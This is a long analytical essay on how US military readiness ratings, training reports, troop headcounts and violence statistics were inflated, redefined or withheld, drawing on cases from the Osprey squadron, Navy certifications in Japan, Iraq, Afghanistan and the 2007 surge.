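Readiness ratings have sometimes revealed serious problems. In 1980 General Edward Meyer, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that he had a "hollow Army", with units that existed on paper but lacked soldiers, especially experienced sergeants. That September, news reports said the Army had rated six of its ten divisions in the United States as not ready for combat. Any inflation in the ratings did not hide the problem. The Army's leaders also wanted money to fix it, so in this case candour served their interests.

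The disputes of the 1990s were more about what the grades meant. In 1998 the service chiefs told senators that readiness had slipped, after more reassuring testimony earlier that year. In November 1999 the Army rated two of its ten divisions C-4, largely because parts of each were peacekeeping in the Balkans and could not have returned in time for a major war. George W. Bush cited the two divisions to criticize the Clinton administration during his 2000 presidential campaign, although by then the Army said that all ten were ready.

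The C-4 grades were a reasonable measure of whether the divisions could fight the war the Army had designed them for, but many people took them as a judgment of the troops. The Army's 2010 rules have a separate grade, the A-level, for a unit's ability to carry out its current assignment. Under those rules, a division doing well in the Balkans could have been rated A-1 and C-4 at once. The episode also gave commanders a reason to avoid reporting C-4, since an honest C-4 rating had become a campaign issue.

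In October 1998 Congress made a readiness reporting system a legal requirement. The *Readiness reporting system* section of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to measure the capability of the armed forces "in an objective, accurate, and timely manner". The services then used the Status of Resources and Training System (SORTS), which was based on the four measured areas. In the following decade the Pentagon began to replace it with the Defense Readiness Reporting System (DRRS), which added a new kind of question.

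Under DRRS a commander also reports whether the unit can perform each of its essential tasks, answering "yes", "qualified yes" or "no". "Qualified yes" means that the commander expects the unit to manage the task but has not seen it do so. A single "no" makes the overall answer "no". Under the 2010 Army rules, commanders use their own judgment for each task, without an algorithm or weighting, but anyone who reports both C-4 and an overall "yes" must explain why. These answers are closer to what a general planning an operation wants to know, so they may be more valid than the C-level. They are probably less reliable, because two commanders could disagree about what the same unit can do.

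The services kept running their own versions until 2018, when Congress prohibited them and required a move to a single system by October 2020. Much of the data now comes from other databases, and software calculates the percentages. But units still report some of the data themselves. Space Force units enter their major equipment by hand, and a commander can correct the number of people available.

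Congress has been inconsistent about checking the data. In August 2018 it required the Pentagon's regular joint readiness reviews to check whether the figures were current and accurate. An act of December 2019 removed the reviews, including this check, from that section of the law. The act also amended the section on reports to Congress, which may have preserved part of the requirement.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in its March 2026 testimony, *Military Readiness*, that readiness had degraded over the previous two decades. Of the nearly 200 recommendations GAO had made in the reports behind this testimony, more than 150 still needed action. GAO's 2025 *Military Readiness* testimony had also concluded that significant work remained.

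These findings concern readiness, not the accuracy of commanders' grades. They rest largely on the services' own information, along with interviews with officials, so they are not an independent count. But inflated reports would make readiness look better than it was, so a finding of poor readiness from the services' own data is harder to dismiss than a finding of good readiness. The most direct response to doubts about accuracy is the Space Force's August 2026 instruction, which added audits of its units' DRRS reports.

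### The Osprey records

The MV-22 Osprey, a Marine Corps aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, is a clear case of false record-keeping. Two crashes in 2000 killed 23 Marines while the Pentagon was deciding whether to approve full production. In January 2001 the Marine Corps removed the commander of the Osprey training squadron after an anonymous letter and an audio tape sent to the Navy's leadership indicated that he had told his mechanics to falsify maintenance records so that more aircraft would appear fit to fly.

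The evidence of falsification was a tape from inside the squadron, so nobody had to infer it from statistics. Marine officials said they had found no link between the records and the crashes, but that doesn't settle whether the records were false. The case can't show how common the practice was elsewhere, but it does show that a commander might falsify the underlying maintenance records, in which case a readiness report could follow every rule and still be wrong. The commander also had a motive beyond his own promotion, since poor figures could have endangered the whole aircraft programme.

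### Expired certifications in the Pacific

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. In August the USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Investigators and reporters then examined the warfare certifications that ships' crews must hold in skills such as seamanship and air defence.

GAO found that 37 per cent of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. The share had grown more than fivefold since its May 2015 report, which implies that it was about 7 per cent or less then. Navy Times' *New evidence of dismal readiness among Navy's Japan-based ships* (2017) reported that over two-thirds of the lapsed certifications had been out of date for at least five months. Some reports misreported the 37 per cent as a share of ships, but the share of ships with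 lapses was higher. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

The two ships in the collisions were worse off than most. *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (The Maritime Executive, 2017) reports that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its certifications and the McCain lacked six of ten, and that the Navy objected to the findings. Certification is an imperfect measure of whether a crew is competent or will keep a proper lookout. But the crews had little chance to keep up with training. In 2015 GAO had found that these ships' operating schedules included no dedicated training periods.

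As with the weapons count in Operation Speedy Express, the evidence was already in the service's own files. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) notes that GAO worked from the Navy's data, which also showed a rising number of maintenance waivers. The Navy had accurate records of its lapsed certifications and kept the ships at sea anyway. An accurate metric doesn't prevent harm if the officers who receive it have a stronger reason to continue operations.

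The certification records may have stayed accurate because certifications expire. If a busy crew does nothing, its record gets worse until someone deliberately renews them. In the Army, much mandatory training is recorded by a soldier or officer ticking a box, so the easiest course for a busy unit is to report success.

### 297 days of training in 256

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) examined what happens when officers have more requirements than time to meet them. Wong and Gerras were both retired Army officers working at the US Army War College. Their best-known figures come from a 2002 study done there, which found that headquarters required company commanders to complete 297 days of training a year when only 256 days were available. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory training and administrative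 tasks in the cycle that prepared them for deployment.

With 256 days available for 297 days of required training, a company could finish at most about 86 per cent of it, assuming that one day cannot satisfy two requirements. To finish everything, the company would have had to overlap at least 41 days' worth of training with other training. Some overlap is plausible, since a field exercise can cover several skills, but the inspector general's finding suggests that it wasn't enough.

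To learn how officers coped, Wong and Gerras talked with "scores of officers", including captains at two Army posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. The officers usually started by denying that they had ever filed a false report. After about 20 minutes they began to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then they told their stories more freely.

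Wong and Gerras concluded that Army officers routinely lie in the course of their duties. One captain said a nine-man squad would have its smartest member take an online course nine times so that every man had a certificate. Another met the quarterly requirement for sexual assault prevention training by having platoons gather round the radio for a one-sentence instruction. A third had for months reported 90 per cent of his vehicles ready, although he believed they would all break down if he was ordered to move them. He thought the figure "carried no weight". Some officers described similar false reporting in their ratings of allied armies.

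Their method can't establish how many officers report falsely, because they don't say exactly how many they interviewed, how they chose them, or what share admitted to it. An interviewer who keeps pressing can also talk people into agreeing with him. That is unlikely to explain most of the stories, given their detail, and officers of different ranks and posts gave similar accounts. The 20 minutes of denial also cast doubt on the hamlet advisers' answers in 1967, since longer conversations might have produced more admissions.

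### Why honest officers report 100 per cent

Nominal compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement without the quality it was meant to secure. A commander who has 256 days to meet 297 days of requirements is 41 days short, so if he is expected to report 100 per cent, some of his compliance has to be nominal. Honesty can affect what he reports, but he still won't have time to meet every requirement in full.

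If ten company commanders each complete 86 per cent of the training and all report it, their battalion commander learns that the requirement is impossible and can tell his superiors. If nine report 100 per cent, the tenth looks like the only one who failed. One officer told Wong and Gerras that a commander who truthfully reported 85 per cent would be seen as a bad leader, because all the others had "somehow managed to do it". *Lying to Ourselves*, a War on the Rocks article on the study, agrees that being the outlier may destroy a career. So each commander has a reason to report 100 per cent even if he would prefer that everyone told the truth, and each false report makes the next honest one riskier.

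Superiors mostly know that these reports are unreliable. Most of the former battalion commanders admitted that the reports they had received were probably too optimistic, and a Pentagon staff officer said that "nobody believes the data". In one brigade, the commander's weekly report was due on Friday, so battalions reported on Thursday and companies on Wednesday, and everyone involved understood that they were describing events that had not yet happened. Captains described much the same situation in 1970, when they told the Army that nobody believed the body count.

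Officers who misreport for long enough may stop noticing that it is dishonest. Wong and Gerras call this ethical fading, a term from behavioural ethics for losing sight of the moral side of a decision. Officers use phrases such as "prioritizing" or "accepting prudent risk", sign so many statements that signing becomes routine, and send the results to a distant office instead of telling a superior in person. Many also believed they were protecting their soldiers' time from pointless demands, and they were sometimes right.

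Several officers defended the practice by saying that they lied only about trivial things and reported enemy contact and casualties promptly and accurately. But one captain had changed the distance between a lieutenant and a bomb blast on a brain-injury report, because he feared that an evacuation would leave a platoon without a leader during a handover. Officers also disagreed about what was trivial. Some thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had fired a weapon by accident, and others regarded it as a serious breach of discipline, so a headquarters cannot know which subordinates considered the subject of a report trivial.

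Wong and Gerras recommended that senior leaders admit the problem, cut the number of requirements, and sometimes accept a truthful report of 85 per cent. They also suggested replacing some officers' signatures with sampling or audits. Cutting requirements would help most where officers lie because they have no time. An audit is the better remedy for a commander like the one in the Osprey squadron, who had a result to protect.

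## Counting trained Iraqi and Afghan forces

An officer in an allied army can have a simpler reason to misreport than the Osprey commander had. If his government sends him pay for every man on his roster, he can keep the wages of men who are not there. Moïse explains that commanders in South Vietnam listed more soldiers than they had and kept some or all of the extra pay. Some of the extra men were ghost soldiers, who did not exist or did not serve. Others were "ornamental", real men whose commanders excused them from duty for a share of their wages.

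Westmoreland guessed that ghost soldiers might make up 10 per cent of the official strength of South Vietnam's forces, and Vann guessed 20 per cent. The official total at the end of 1972 was 1,089,139, so about 109,000 men would be missing by Westmoreland's guess and 218,000 by Vann's. The Americans used the South Vietnamese government's figures and had no count of their own to check the guesses against. The growth of these forces was more certain than their size. The official total rose by 113 per cent between 1964 and 1972. Even if the share of ghosts had doubled from 10 to 20 per cent in that time, the number of real soldiers would have risen by 89 per cent.

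### Authorized, assigned and present

A headcount can mean at least three things. Authorized strength is the number of posts a government has approved, assigned strength is the number of names on the roster, and strength present for duty is the number of people there and able to work on a given day.

Suppose a battalion has 600 authorized posts and 550 names on its roster. Sixty of the names belong to ghost soldiers, and another 90 soldiers are on leave, in hospital or on courses, so 400 turn up. A minister can say that the battalion has 600, 550 or 400 men and cite an official document each time. The roster makes the battalion look 92 per cent full, but real soldiers fill only 82 per cent of its posts, and soldiers who could fight that day fill only 67 per cent.

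Officials also quote the number of people they have trained, which rises with every graduating class and doesn't fall when graduates quit, desert or die.

### Iraq

After the 2003 invasion, the United States disbanded Iraq's army and began training a new army and police force. Early in 2004, American officials said that more than 200,000 Iraqis were serving in the security forces. That September, President George W. Bush said that nearly 100,000 were fully trained and equipped. The totals differed because the first included everyone on the rolls, including many police who had never gone through the new training, while the second included only those who had finished it and received equipment.

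This redefinition made the figure more useful and the government's record look worse, two months before a presidential election. In March 2005 GAO told Congress that the police figure still included officers who were absent from duty, because the Iraqi interior ministry was not getting reliable reports from police forces around the country.

American commanders also graded Iraqi battalions on four levels. A level 1 battalion could plan, carry out and supply its own operations without help, and a level 2 battalion could lead them with American support. Level 3 battalions fought alongside American units, and level 4 battalions were still forming. In September 2005 General George Casey, the American commander in Iraq, told senators that the number of battalions at level 1 had fallen from three to one.

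Several senators thought this meant the training was going backwards. Casey and his colleagues replied that level 1 was a very demanding standard, and that the battalions able to lead with American support mattered more and were increasing. They had a point, since a new commander or a shortage of trucks could account for the loss of two battalions. The fall also suggests that the graders were willing to lower a grade. But the reply drew attention away from level 1, the level that would let American troops leave, to battalions that still needed them.

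In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, from an army that was much larger on paper. That November the new prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, told parliament that investigators had found 50,000 ghost soldiers on the payroll. He had taken office after the defeat and could blame his predecessor for the army's condition, so he had less reason than most leaders to hide the problem and some reason to exaggerate it. The timing still reflects badly on the Iraqi government, which could have checked its payroll at any point before Mosul fell.

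### Four Afghan rating systems

The United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghanistan's army and police to build a force that could defend the country by itself. Much of the public information about how it measured these forces comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created in 2008 to audit the American effort. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) lists four systems that American and allied officers used in turn to grade Afghan units.

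| System | In use | Top grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability Milestones | July 2005 to April 2010 | Mission capable, may require specified assistance | May be capable of conducting portions of missions, reliant on support |
| Commander's Unit Assessment Tool | April 2010 to July 2013 | Independent with advisors (final wording) | Established (final wording) |
| Regional status report | September 2013 to January 2015 | Fully capable | Established |
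| Monthly assessment report | From January 2015 | Sustainable | In development |

A grade in one system had no fixed equivalent in the next. "Fully capable" was the best grade in 2014 and the second best in 2015, so a headquarters could keep the same label and drop a place in the ranking. According to SIGAR, the systems also emphasized different inputs, covered different levels of command and set different thresholds for each grade. A graph joining the four series would therefore show changes in the rules as well as changes in the Afghan forces.

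The wording changed most within the second system, between 2010 and 2011.

| Rank | April 2010 | July 2010 | October 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Effective with advisors | Independent | Independent | Independent with advisors |
| Second | Effective with assistance | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors |
| Fourth | Barely effective | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Developing | Developing with partners |
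| Worst | Ineffective | Ineffective | Established | Established |

Between September and October 2010, the label for the worst category of Afghan units changed from "ineffective" to "established", so a unit could get a better-sounding rating even if nothing about it had changed. An officer could then show his superiors a chart with no ineffective Afghan units. The new label suited newly formed battalions better than the old one, but it also covered older units that had failed, which hid the difference between them.

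SIGAR calls "independent with advisors" self-contradictory and says it was the highest grade in both April 2010 and August 2011. Its own chart, which is more detailed and probably right, lists "effective with advisors" for April 2010 and plain "independent" from July. If so, the top grade changed in August 2011 from "independent" to "independent with advisors", a weaker claim. Afghan units still relied on the Americans for air strikes, medical evacuation and intelligence, so calling them simply independent would have been false. The new grade was more accurate, but a unit could reach it and still be unable to fight after its advisers went home.

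SIGAR concluded that the military had used these systems to create an illusion of progress. It points to the American surge of 2009 to 2012, when officers were under pressure to show gains and reporting became selective or too positive. James Mattis, a general who later became secretary of defense, told SIGAR that "strategy, more than metrics, drove things." A hostile blog post, emptywheel's *SIGAR Widely Cited 352000 ANSF Force Size Is Not Validated* (2013), goes further, claiming that the trainers rewrote the criteria in 2010 because they could not otherwise show enough progress. The dates fit, but the same post quotes SIGAR's finding that the Capability Milestones had not produced reliable or consistent assessments. That was a good reason to replace them, but it does not justify renaming the worst grade six months later.

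### The 2010 audit and the district that graduated

SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) examined the Capability Milestones just after the command had dropped them. Its most telling example is Baghlan-e Jadid, a district in northern Afghanistan. American mentors gave the district's police the top rating in August 2008, and IPS News reports that the police kept it until the district "graduated" in June 2009. When SIGAR's inspectors asked to visit in February 2010, American police mentors refused to escort them. By then the district was "overrun", according to elEconomista's *System to assess Afghan forces flawed*.

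The rating may have been right when the mentors gave it, since security could have worsened in the eight months after graduation. But if mentors stopped grading a district once it graduated, as the word suggests, the system would never have recorded its collapse. The top-rated districts would have stayed in the count of successes without being checked again.

The old milestones recorded mainly what a unit had received, such as equipment and training, and missed bad leadership and corruption. Before the audit came out, Colonel Dennis Devery, an American officer who worked on the Afghan forces, said it had become clear that the ratings were not showing the forces' real readiness. Dawn carried his remarks in June 2010. The command deserves some credit for replacing the system two months before SIGAR published the audit.

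The milestones also gave Afghan commanders who wanted to keep American fuel and air strikes a reason to score badly, because a unit that improved could lose its coalition support. But their American mentors wanted to show progress, and the mentors filled in the ratings.

Many mentors were poorly placed to judge Afghan units. In 2008 and 2009 the American military filled only about a third of the posts on the teams it embedded with those units. Advisers usually stayed six to 12 months, and building a working relationship could take three months. According to SIGAR, one former member of a training team was an airman who had to teach an Afghan soldier how to be a soldier. In the most dangerous areas, some police mentors advised by radio. Hamlet advisers in Vietnam had the same difficulty, because they graded places they could not visit and relied on local officials to describe them.

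The Afghan special forces were an exception. Their American trainers lived and fought alongside them, which probably made the Afghans better soldiers and also meant that the people who assessed them had seen them fight. By the end of 2013, these units operated almost entirely on their own.

As American forces withdrew, fewer advisers were left to rate Afghan forces. SIGAR warned in 2014 that the Pentagon had no plan for collecting and validating assessments during the drawdown, and would have to let the Afghans rate themselves. *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces Bogus* (2014), a Military.com article, contrasts this warning with the high marks that American commanders were giving. "Bogus" overstates SIGAR's findings, since an unvalidated grade may still be correct. By 2016 SIGAR was telling Congress that many Afghan figures looked like data but were usually "qualitative assessments using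 questionable definitions".

### Ghost soldiers and police

The number of Afghan soldiers and police was as doubtful as their grades. According to American Security Project, SIGAR found that the police totals in the interior ministry's various records for 30 September 2010 ranged from 111,774 to 125,218. Even the lowest total may have been too high, because all of the records could have included ghosts, meaning people who were listed but did not serve. In 2013 SIGAR warned that the widely cited figure of 352,000 for the whole Afghan force had not been validated.

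The Americans knew that some of the Afghan soldiers and police on the payroll did not exist. In 2013 Ashraf Ghani, who became president the next year, told the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) that the United States was paying ghost soldiers, police and officials, according to Task & Purpose, an online military magazine. SIGAR estimated that about $300 million a year went to police whose existence nobody could verify. In 2020 the American training command passed on an Afghan government assessment that 50 to 70 per cent of police positions in a handful of provinces were ghosts, Task & Purpose reported that July. The Afghan government had little reason to invent such an embarrassing result, but these contested provinces may have been the worst in the country, so the figures can't be taken as a national rate.

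Paying soldiers in cash made the fraud easy. Many had no bank account, so an intermediary called a trusted agent withdrew their wages and handed them over, sometimes keeping as much as half. A commander who controlled the cash could also collect the wages of absent men. Soldiers who lost half their pay had less reason to stay.

High turnover also made it easier to keep ghosts on the rolls, because commanders could use the names and genuine papers of real people who had left. SIGAR reported in 2017 that the Afghan army lost about a third of its members every year and the police about a fifth. If a 600-man battalion lost 200 men a year and its commander left each name on the roster for three extra months, he would have about 50 ghosts at any time, or 8 per cent of the battalion. Slow record-keeping under an honest commander would produce the same surplus, so no one could tell from the roster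 alone which ghosts were the result of theft.

The American training command tried four automated systems to pay enrolled soldiers directly, the last of them an electronic personnel and payroll system. It acknowledged that these would not eliminate ghost soldiers completely. Its officials were also reluctant to withhold money from the Afghan ministries over bad records, because they believed this would hurt units in the field. This was defensible during a war, but it meant that a commander who padded his roster ran little risk.

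### Classifying the figures

In October 2017 the American command restricted figures that SIGAR had been publishing on the Afghan forces, including their strength and attrition. At a House hearing the next month, Stephen Lynch, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the retroactive classification of force levels a disturbing development and said he had tried for years to find out how many Afghans the United States had trained. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Overview of 16 Years of Involvement in Afghanistan* (2018) records his remarks and lists among its documents a SIGAR memo on the data the command had classified or restricted.

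The command defended withholding the figures by saying they belonged to the Afghan government, which had asked it to keep them secret. There was a military case for secrecy, since the Taliban could have used attrition figures for individual units to choose where to attack, and bad national figures could have discouraged recruits. That case is weaker for national totals, from which an enemy could learn little about any particular base, and for older figures that were already public. The Afghan government also had a motive beyond security, because the figures were evidence of how it was using donors' money.

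This looks like selective publication because the series stopped when its contents were awkward, though the timing doesn't prove the motive. In 2023 SIGAR, working only from unclassified information, still had to rely on its 2017 attrition rates and noted that more recent reporting gave no specific figures. Members of Congress with clearance could still see the restricted data, but taxpayers and most outside analysts could not. Within two years of the restriction, the command also stopped rating which districts the government controlled.

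### What officials knew before the collapse

In April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that the last American troops would leave, and said the United States had trained and equipped a standing Afghan force of over 300,000. In July he said the Afghan troops were as well equipped as any army in the world and faced about 75,000 Taliban. On 9 August, six days before Kabul fell, the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, said he had "the proof" that the force had over 300,000 soldiers and police.

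The 300,000 figure seems to have been a count of names on official records. The payroll system listed 112,924 police in August 2021, and the defence ministry's records had shown about 181,000 personnel in 2019, a total of roughly 294,000. Jonathan Schroden, a military analyst, had estimated that 96,000 people in the army and air force and 83,000 in the police were present each day, or 179,000 in all. By his estimate, the Afghan forces still outnumbered the Taliban by more than two to one, compared with the four to one that Biden's figures implied.

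Khalid Payenda, the acting finance minister until shortly before the government fell, put the real number at 40,000 to 50,000 at best. "The rest were all ghosts," he said, in an interview that SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) quotes. His ministry handled the government's money, so he was well placed to suspect fraud. But he spoke after the defeat, when ghosts were a convenient explanation for it, and the quoted remarks don't explain how he reached his figure. His figure is about a quarter of Schroden's, and the difference is too large to treat either as established, though both are far below 300,000.

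The police records from that summer show why the official figure deserved little trust.

| Date in 2021 | Police on the payroll system | Reported present for duty | Implied number present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 111,850 | 96.5% | about 107,900 |
| 29 July | 112,431 | 94.2% | about 105,900 |
| 14 August | 112,924 | 93.5% | about 105,600 |

By the last of these dates the Taliban had seized most of the country, yet the number of police reported present had fallen by only about 2 per cent and the number on the payroll had risen. Delayed reporting may explain some of this, since police chiefs who were fleeing were unlikely to update their rosters. But whether false or out of date, the records did not measure who was at work.

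Officials knew that their count of Afghan soldiers was unreliable, but they did not know the true number. SIGAR's audit of army salaries, published in July 2022, concluded that the Pentagon had not known the army's real strength despite "obvious red flags" that the Afghan ministry was overstating it. Pentagon officials agreed that the ministry's figures were unreliable, but said the payroll system had given them their first sign of rising desertions, after Ramadan ended in May 2021. Officials continued to use the total in public without a margin of error.

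They also knew about other weaknesses. The Afghan air force, the government's greatest advantage over the Taliban, was not expected to be self-sufficient until at least 2030, and in May 2021 the Americans withdrew the contractors who maintained its aircraft on site. Michael McKinley, ambassador in Kabul from 2014 to 2016, told SIGAR that he and others had discussed a collapse five years before it happened, though theirs was a minority opinion. Carter Malkasian, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled that by 2012 very few people thought the United States could defeat the insurgency and leave the Afghan government fully in control. These recollections date from after the collapse, when it was easier to claim foresight, but several of the speakers were admitting that they had served a policy they doubted.

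SIGAR treats bad numbers as a secondary cause of the collapse. Its account begins with the decision by two presidents to withdraw, which destroyed the Afghans' morale. The United States carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019 but limited them after its 2020 agreement with the Taliban. Ghani kept replacing commanders with loyalists, and the Taliban negotiated the surrender of one district after another. SIGAR also lists eight longer-term causes, including the lack of effective oversight and assessment, and corruption, one form of which was ghost soldiers.

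The Pentagon disputed parts of this account. It told SIGAR in February 2023 that American officials had spent 2020 and 2021 reassuring Afghan leaders that their army was "a very capable force". It also denied that the United States had built a copy of its own military, and described the Afghan force as light infantry with a very capable air force. SIGAR complained that the Pentagon had missed every deadline for answering its questions. SIGAR's evidence was also limited, because it drew heavily on its own earlier reports, interviewed no Taliban officials and saw no classified material.

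The officials SIGAR interviewed for its final report disagreed about whether the Afghan army could have survived if the Americans had stayed. Hugo Llorens, a former head of the embassy in Kabul, thought the United States had been "on the winning end". Malkasian saw very little evidence that the Afghan forces would have succeeded even without an announced withdrawal. An accurate headcount would not have settled the matter, because it would have included real soldiers who were about to flee. When the Taliban took their first provincial capital, Zaranj, on 6 August, a member of parliament from the province said there had been no fight because the soldiers, police and officials there had fled to Iran.

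## Disputed violence statistics in Iraq in 2007

In 2007 the American command in Iraq kept detailed records of violence, whereas officials who quoted the size of the Afghan army had no reliable count. Nobody has shown that the command falsified its records, but critics accused it of manipulating the figures, mostly because of how it decided which deaths were "sectarian".

Sunni and Shia armed groups had been killing each other's civilians in growing numbers since February 2006, when bombers struck the Golden Dome Mosque, a Shia shrine in Samarra. In January 2007 President Bush announced what became known as the surge, an increase of almost 30,000 American troops, most of whom went to Baghdad. A new security plan for the city began in mid-February, and the last of the extra brigades were in place by mid-June. The surge's main purpose was to stop sectarian killings, so both its supporters and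 its critics in Washington judged it largely by how many there were.

### What counted as sectarian

Multi-National Force-Iraq (MNF-I) combined reports from Iraqi authorities with the Significant Activities reports its own units filed on incidents they knew of. Colonel Steven Boylan, spokesman for the MNF-I commander, General David Petraeus, described the Iraqi reports as "unverified", according to *Civilian casualties*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the war.

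The Iraqi reports could be too high or too low. The United Nations put the number of civilians killed in 2006 at 34,452, and the Iraqi government put it at 12,357. In 2007 the government stopped giving the UN its figures, apparently because it believed that officials in its own ministries were inflating them for political purposes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. defends sectarian death figures*. A Sunni member of parliament suspected instead that officials were leaving out sectarian deaths in cities other than Baghdad.

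Petraeus argued in his *Report to Congress on the Situation in Iraq* (2007) that the data had improved because more of his troops were living among Iraqis. If he was right, the extra troops should have found deaths that the command would have missed earlier. That would have raised the totals, so better detection cannot explain why they fell.

MNF-I's definition of ethno-sectarian violence became public that September, when a reporter obtained it through a freedom of information request. According to Talking Points Memo's *Petraeus’ Sectarian Death Count Methodology*, attackers and victims had to belong to different ethnic or religious groups, and the main motive had to be ethnic or religious. Analysts usually had to infer the motive from the place and the method. Signs of torture, bound wrists or a shot to the head pointed to a sectarian execution. Analysts used Iraqi as well as American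 reports for executions, murders and kidnappings.

The definition of sectarian violence excluded attacks on American troops, the Iraqi government and its security forces. A Sunni insurgent's killing of a Shia policeman therefore did not count as sectarian, but his killing of a Shia shopkeeper would have.

The sectarian total also left out attacks on civilians of the attacker's own sect. The Senate Democratic Caucus reproduced a Washington Post passage in which a military spokesman said MNF-I could seldom track such violence accurately and did not do so "to any significant degree". The omission mattered because rival Shia factions were fighting each other in the south. In an internal briefing, analysts at MNC-I (2007), the corps headquarters under MNF-I, expected sectarian violence to stay low partly because of "intra-sectarian tensions among Shi'a militias" and an order to cease operations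 from Moqtada al-Sadr, the cleric who led the largest Shia militia. By this reasoning, the sectarian total could stay low because militiamen were busy fighting other Shia, even if that fighting harmed civilians.

### Car bombs

American officials changed their treatment of bombings between 2006 and 2007. At the end of August 2006 a general announced that Baghdad's daily murder rate had fallen 46 per cent in a month, but the city morgue's figures for violent deaths showed a fall of only 15 per cent. Salon's *When is a murder not a “murder”?* (2006) explains that the military had excluded deaths from car bombs, suicide attacks and roadside bombs from its murder count.

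The figures that officials quoted in April 2007 as early evidence that the surge was working also omitted bombings, according to Youssef's *U.S. Officials Exclude Car Bombs in Touting Drop in Iraq Violence*. Bush argued in a television interview that judging success by whether car bombings ended would hand the bombers a victory. That may be a good reason not to promise an end to bombings, but it isn't a reason to leave their victims out of a measure of public safety. Deaths from explosives were rising at the time, from 323 in March to 365 in the first 24 days of April, or from about ten a day to about 15, according to The NewStandard's *U.S. excluding car-bomb deaths to show ‘surge’ progress* (2007).

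By September the count of sectarian deaths was more complete. According to a note on Petraeus's chart, it included car bombs whose motive was clearly sectarian. The corps briefing lists 300 sectarian attacks and 884 deaths for August. In the last week of the month, 56 attacks killed 81 people, or about 1.4 per attack. At that rate, 300 attacks would have killed about 430 people, some 450 fewer than the total. A single bombing in northern Iraq that month killed as many as 400 people, and MNF-I had almost certainly counted it. The complaint that the count left out car bombs was therefore fair in April but not in September.

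### The auditors and the general

In May 2007 Congress asked GAO to judge whether the Iraqi government had met 18 benchmarks, one of which was to reduce sectarian violence and eliminate militia control of local security. GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007), published on 4 September, rated this benchmark "not met". GAO said it could not determine whether sectarian violence had fallen, because that required knowing the killers' intent. It looked instead at attacks on civilians, whatever the motive, and found that the daily average had stayed about the same for six months.

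GAO's evidence came from the same command as Petraeus's. *Iraq war has become a battle of statistics* (2007), an Associated Press story published by HeraldNet, describes a Defense Intelligence Agency chart, based on MNF-I data, that shows attacks on Iraqi civilians falling 10 per cent, from 897 in January to 808 in July. GAO could reasonably call that "about the same". But attacks and deaths can change differently, because one attack can kill one person or hundreds.

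Petraeus testified on 10 and 11 September that civilian deaths from all but natural causes had fallen by over 45 per cent since December, and sectarian deaths by over 55 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the monthly numbers behind the first percentage, and the Los Angeles Times gives those behind the second. The newspaper also obtained totals from sources in the Iraqi ministries. Salon's *Do Petraeus' numbers hold up?* (2007) compares his claim with the Associated Press's monthly tally.

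| Who counted | What they counted | December 2006 | August 2007 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNF-I | All violent civilian deaths | about 3,000 | about 1,500 | over 45% |
| MNF-I | Sectarian deaths only | about 2,200 | under 1,000 | over 55% |
| Iraqi ministries | Civilian deaths from war-related violence | 2,075 | 1,773 | 15% |
| Associated Press | Civilian deaths | 2,172 | 1,809 | 17% |

The definition of "sectarian" explains only the difference between MNF-I's two figures. It can't explain why MNF-I found that all civilian deaths had fallen by nearly half while the Associated Press found that they had fallen by a sixth, since both were trying to count much the same thing. They disagreed most about December, when MNF-I's total was about 800 higher than the Associated Press's. MNF-I's count of sectarian deaths alone that month exceeded the ministries' count of all civilian deaths. In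 August, MNF-I's total was about 300 lower than the Associated Press's.

The Associated Press regarded its tally as a minimum, because many killings went unreported. Reporters may have missed more deaths in December, when death squads were leaving bodies around Baghdad a few at a time, than in August, when a large share of the victims died in one famous bombing. If so, the steeper fall in MNF-I's count would be closer to the truth, but this would not explain why MNF-I counted fewer deaths than the reporters in August. The close match between the ministries' figures and the Associated Press tally is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency relied partly on Iraqi police, hospitals and morgues.

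### Why December

The size of the fall depended heavily on the starting month. December was the peak, and starting from a peak tends to make any fall look larger. Petraeus had a case for using December, because his predecessor had concluded that month that the existing strategy was failing. Comparing seasons is less sensitive to one bad month. Brookings, a Washington research institute, used Petraeus's numbers to compare the summer with the previous winter. It found that civilian deaths had fallen by about a third and sectarian killings in Baghdad by 65 per cent, compared with the 45 and 80 per cent he gave.

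Using December 2006 as the baseline also obscured when sectarian attacks fell. The command told the Washington Post that attacks had reached more than 1,600 in December and dropped to 600 by March, and the newspaper found that they had stayed near that level since. Media Matters (2007), a liberal group that monitors the American press, quotes the passage. By these figures, most of the improvement came three months before the last extra brigades arrived. The March figure was also only slightly below that of March 2006. A White House fact sheet had compared the current level with "last year" without explaining that this meant December.

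Even the December number is uncertain. The command described 1,600 as the number of attacks, but earlier in the summer the same figure had appeared as the number of people murdered, in about 1,100 incidents. Petraeus's chart then showed about 2,200 deaths for the same month. The increase might come from adding bombings or from late reports. Informed Comment (2007), a blog on the Middle East, criticized four successive Pentagon reports for shifting terms and imprecise graphs, and for undercounting that always made recent months look like progress. If the newest figures are always incomplete, the criticism about undercounting is sound. The published reports made it difficult to tell a late correction from a new definition.

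### Disagreement among the intelligence agencies

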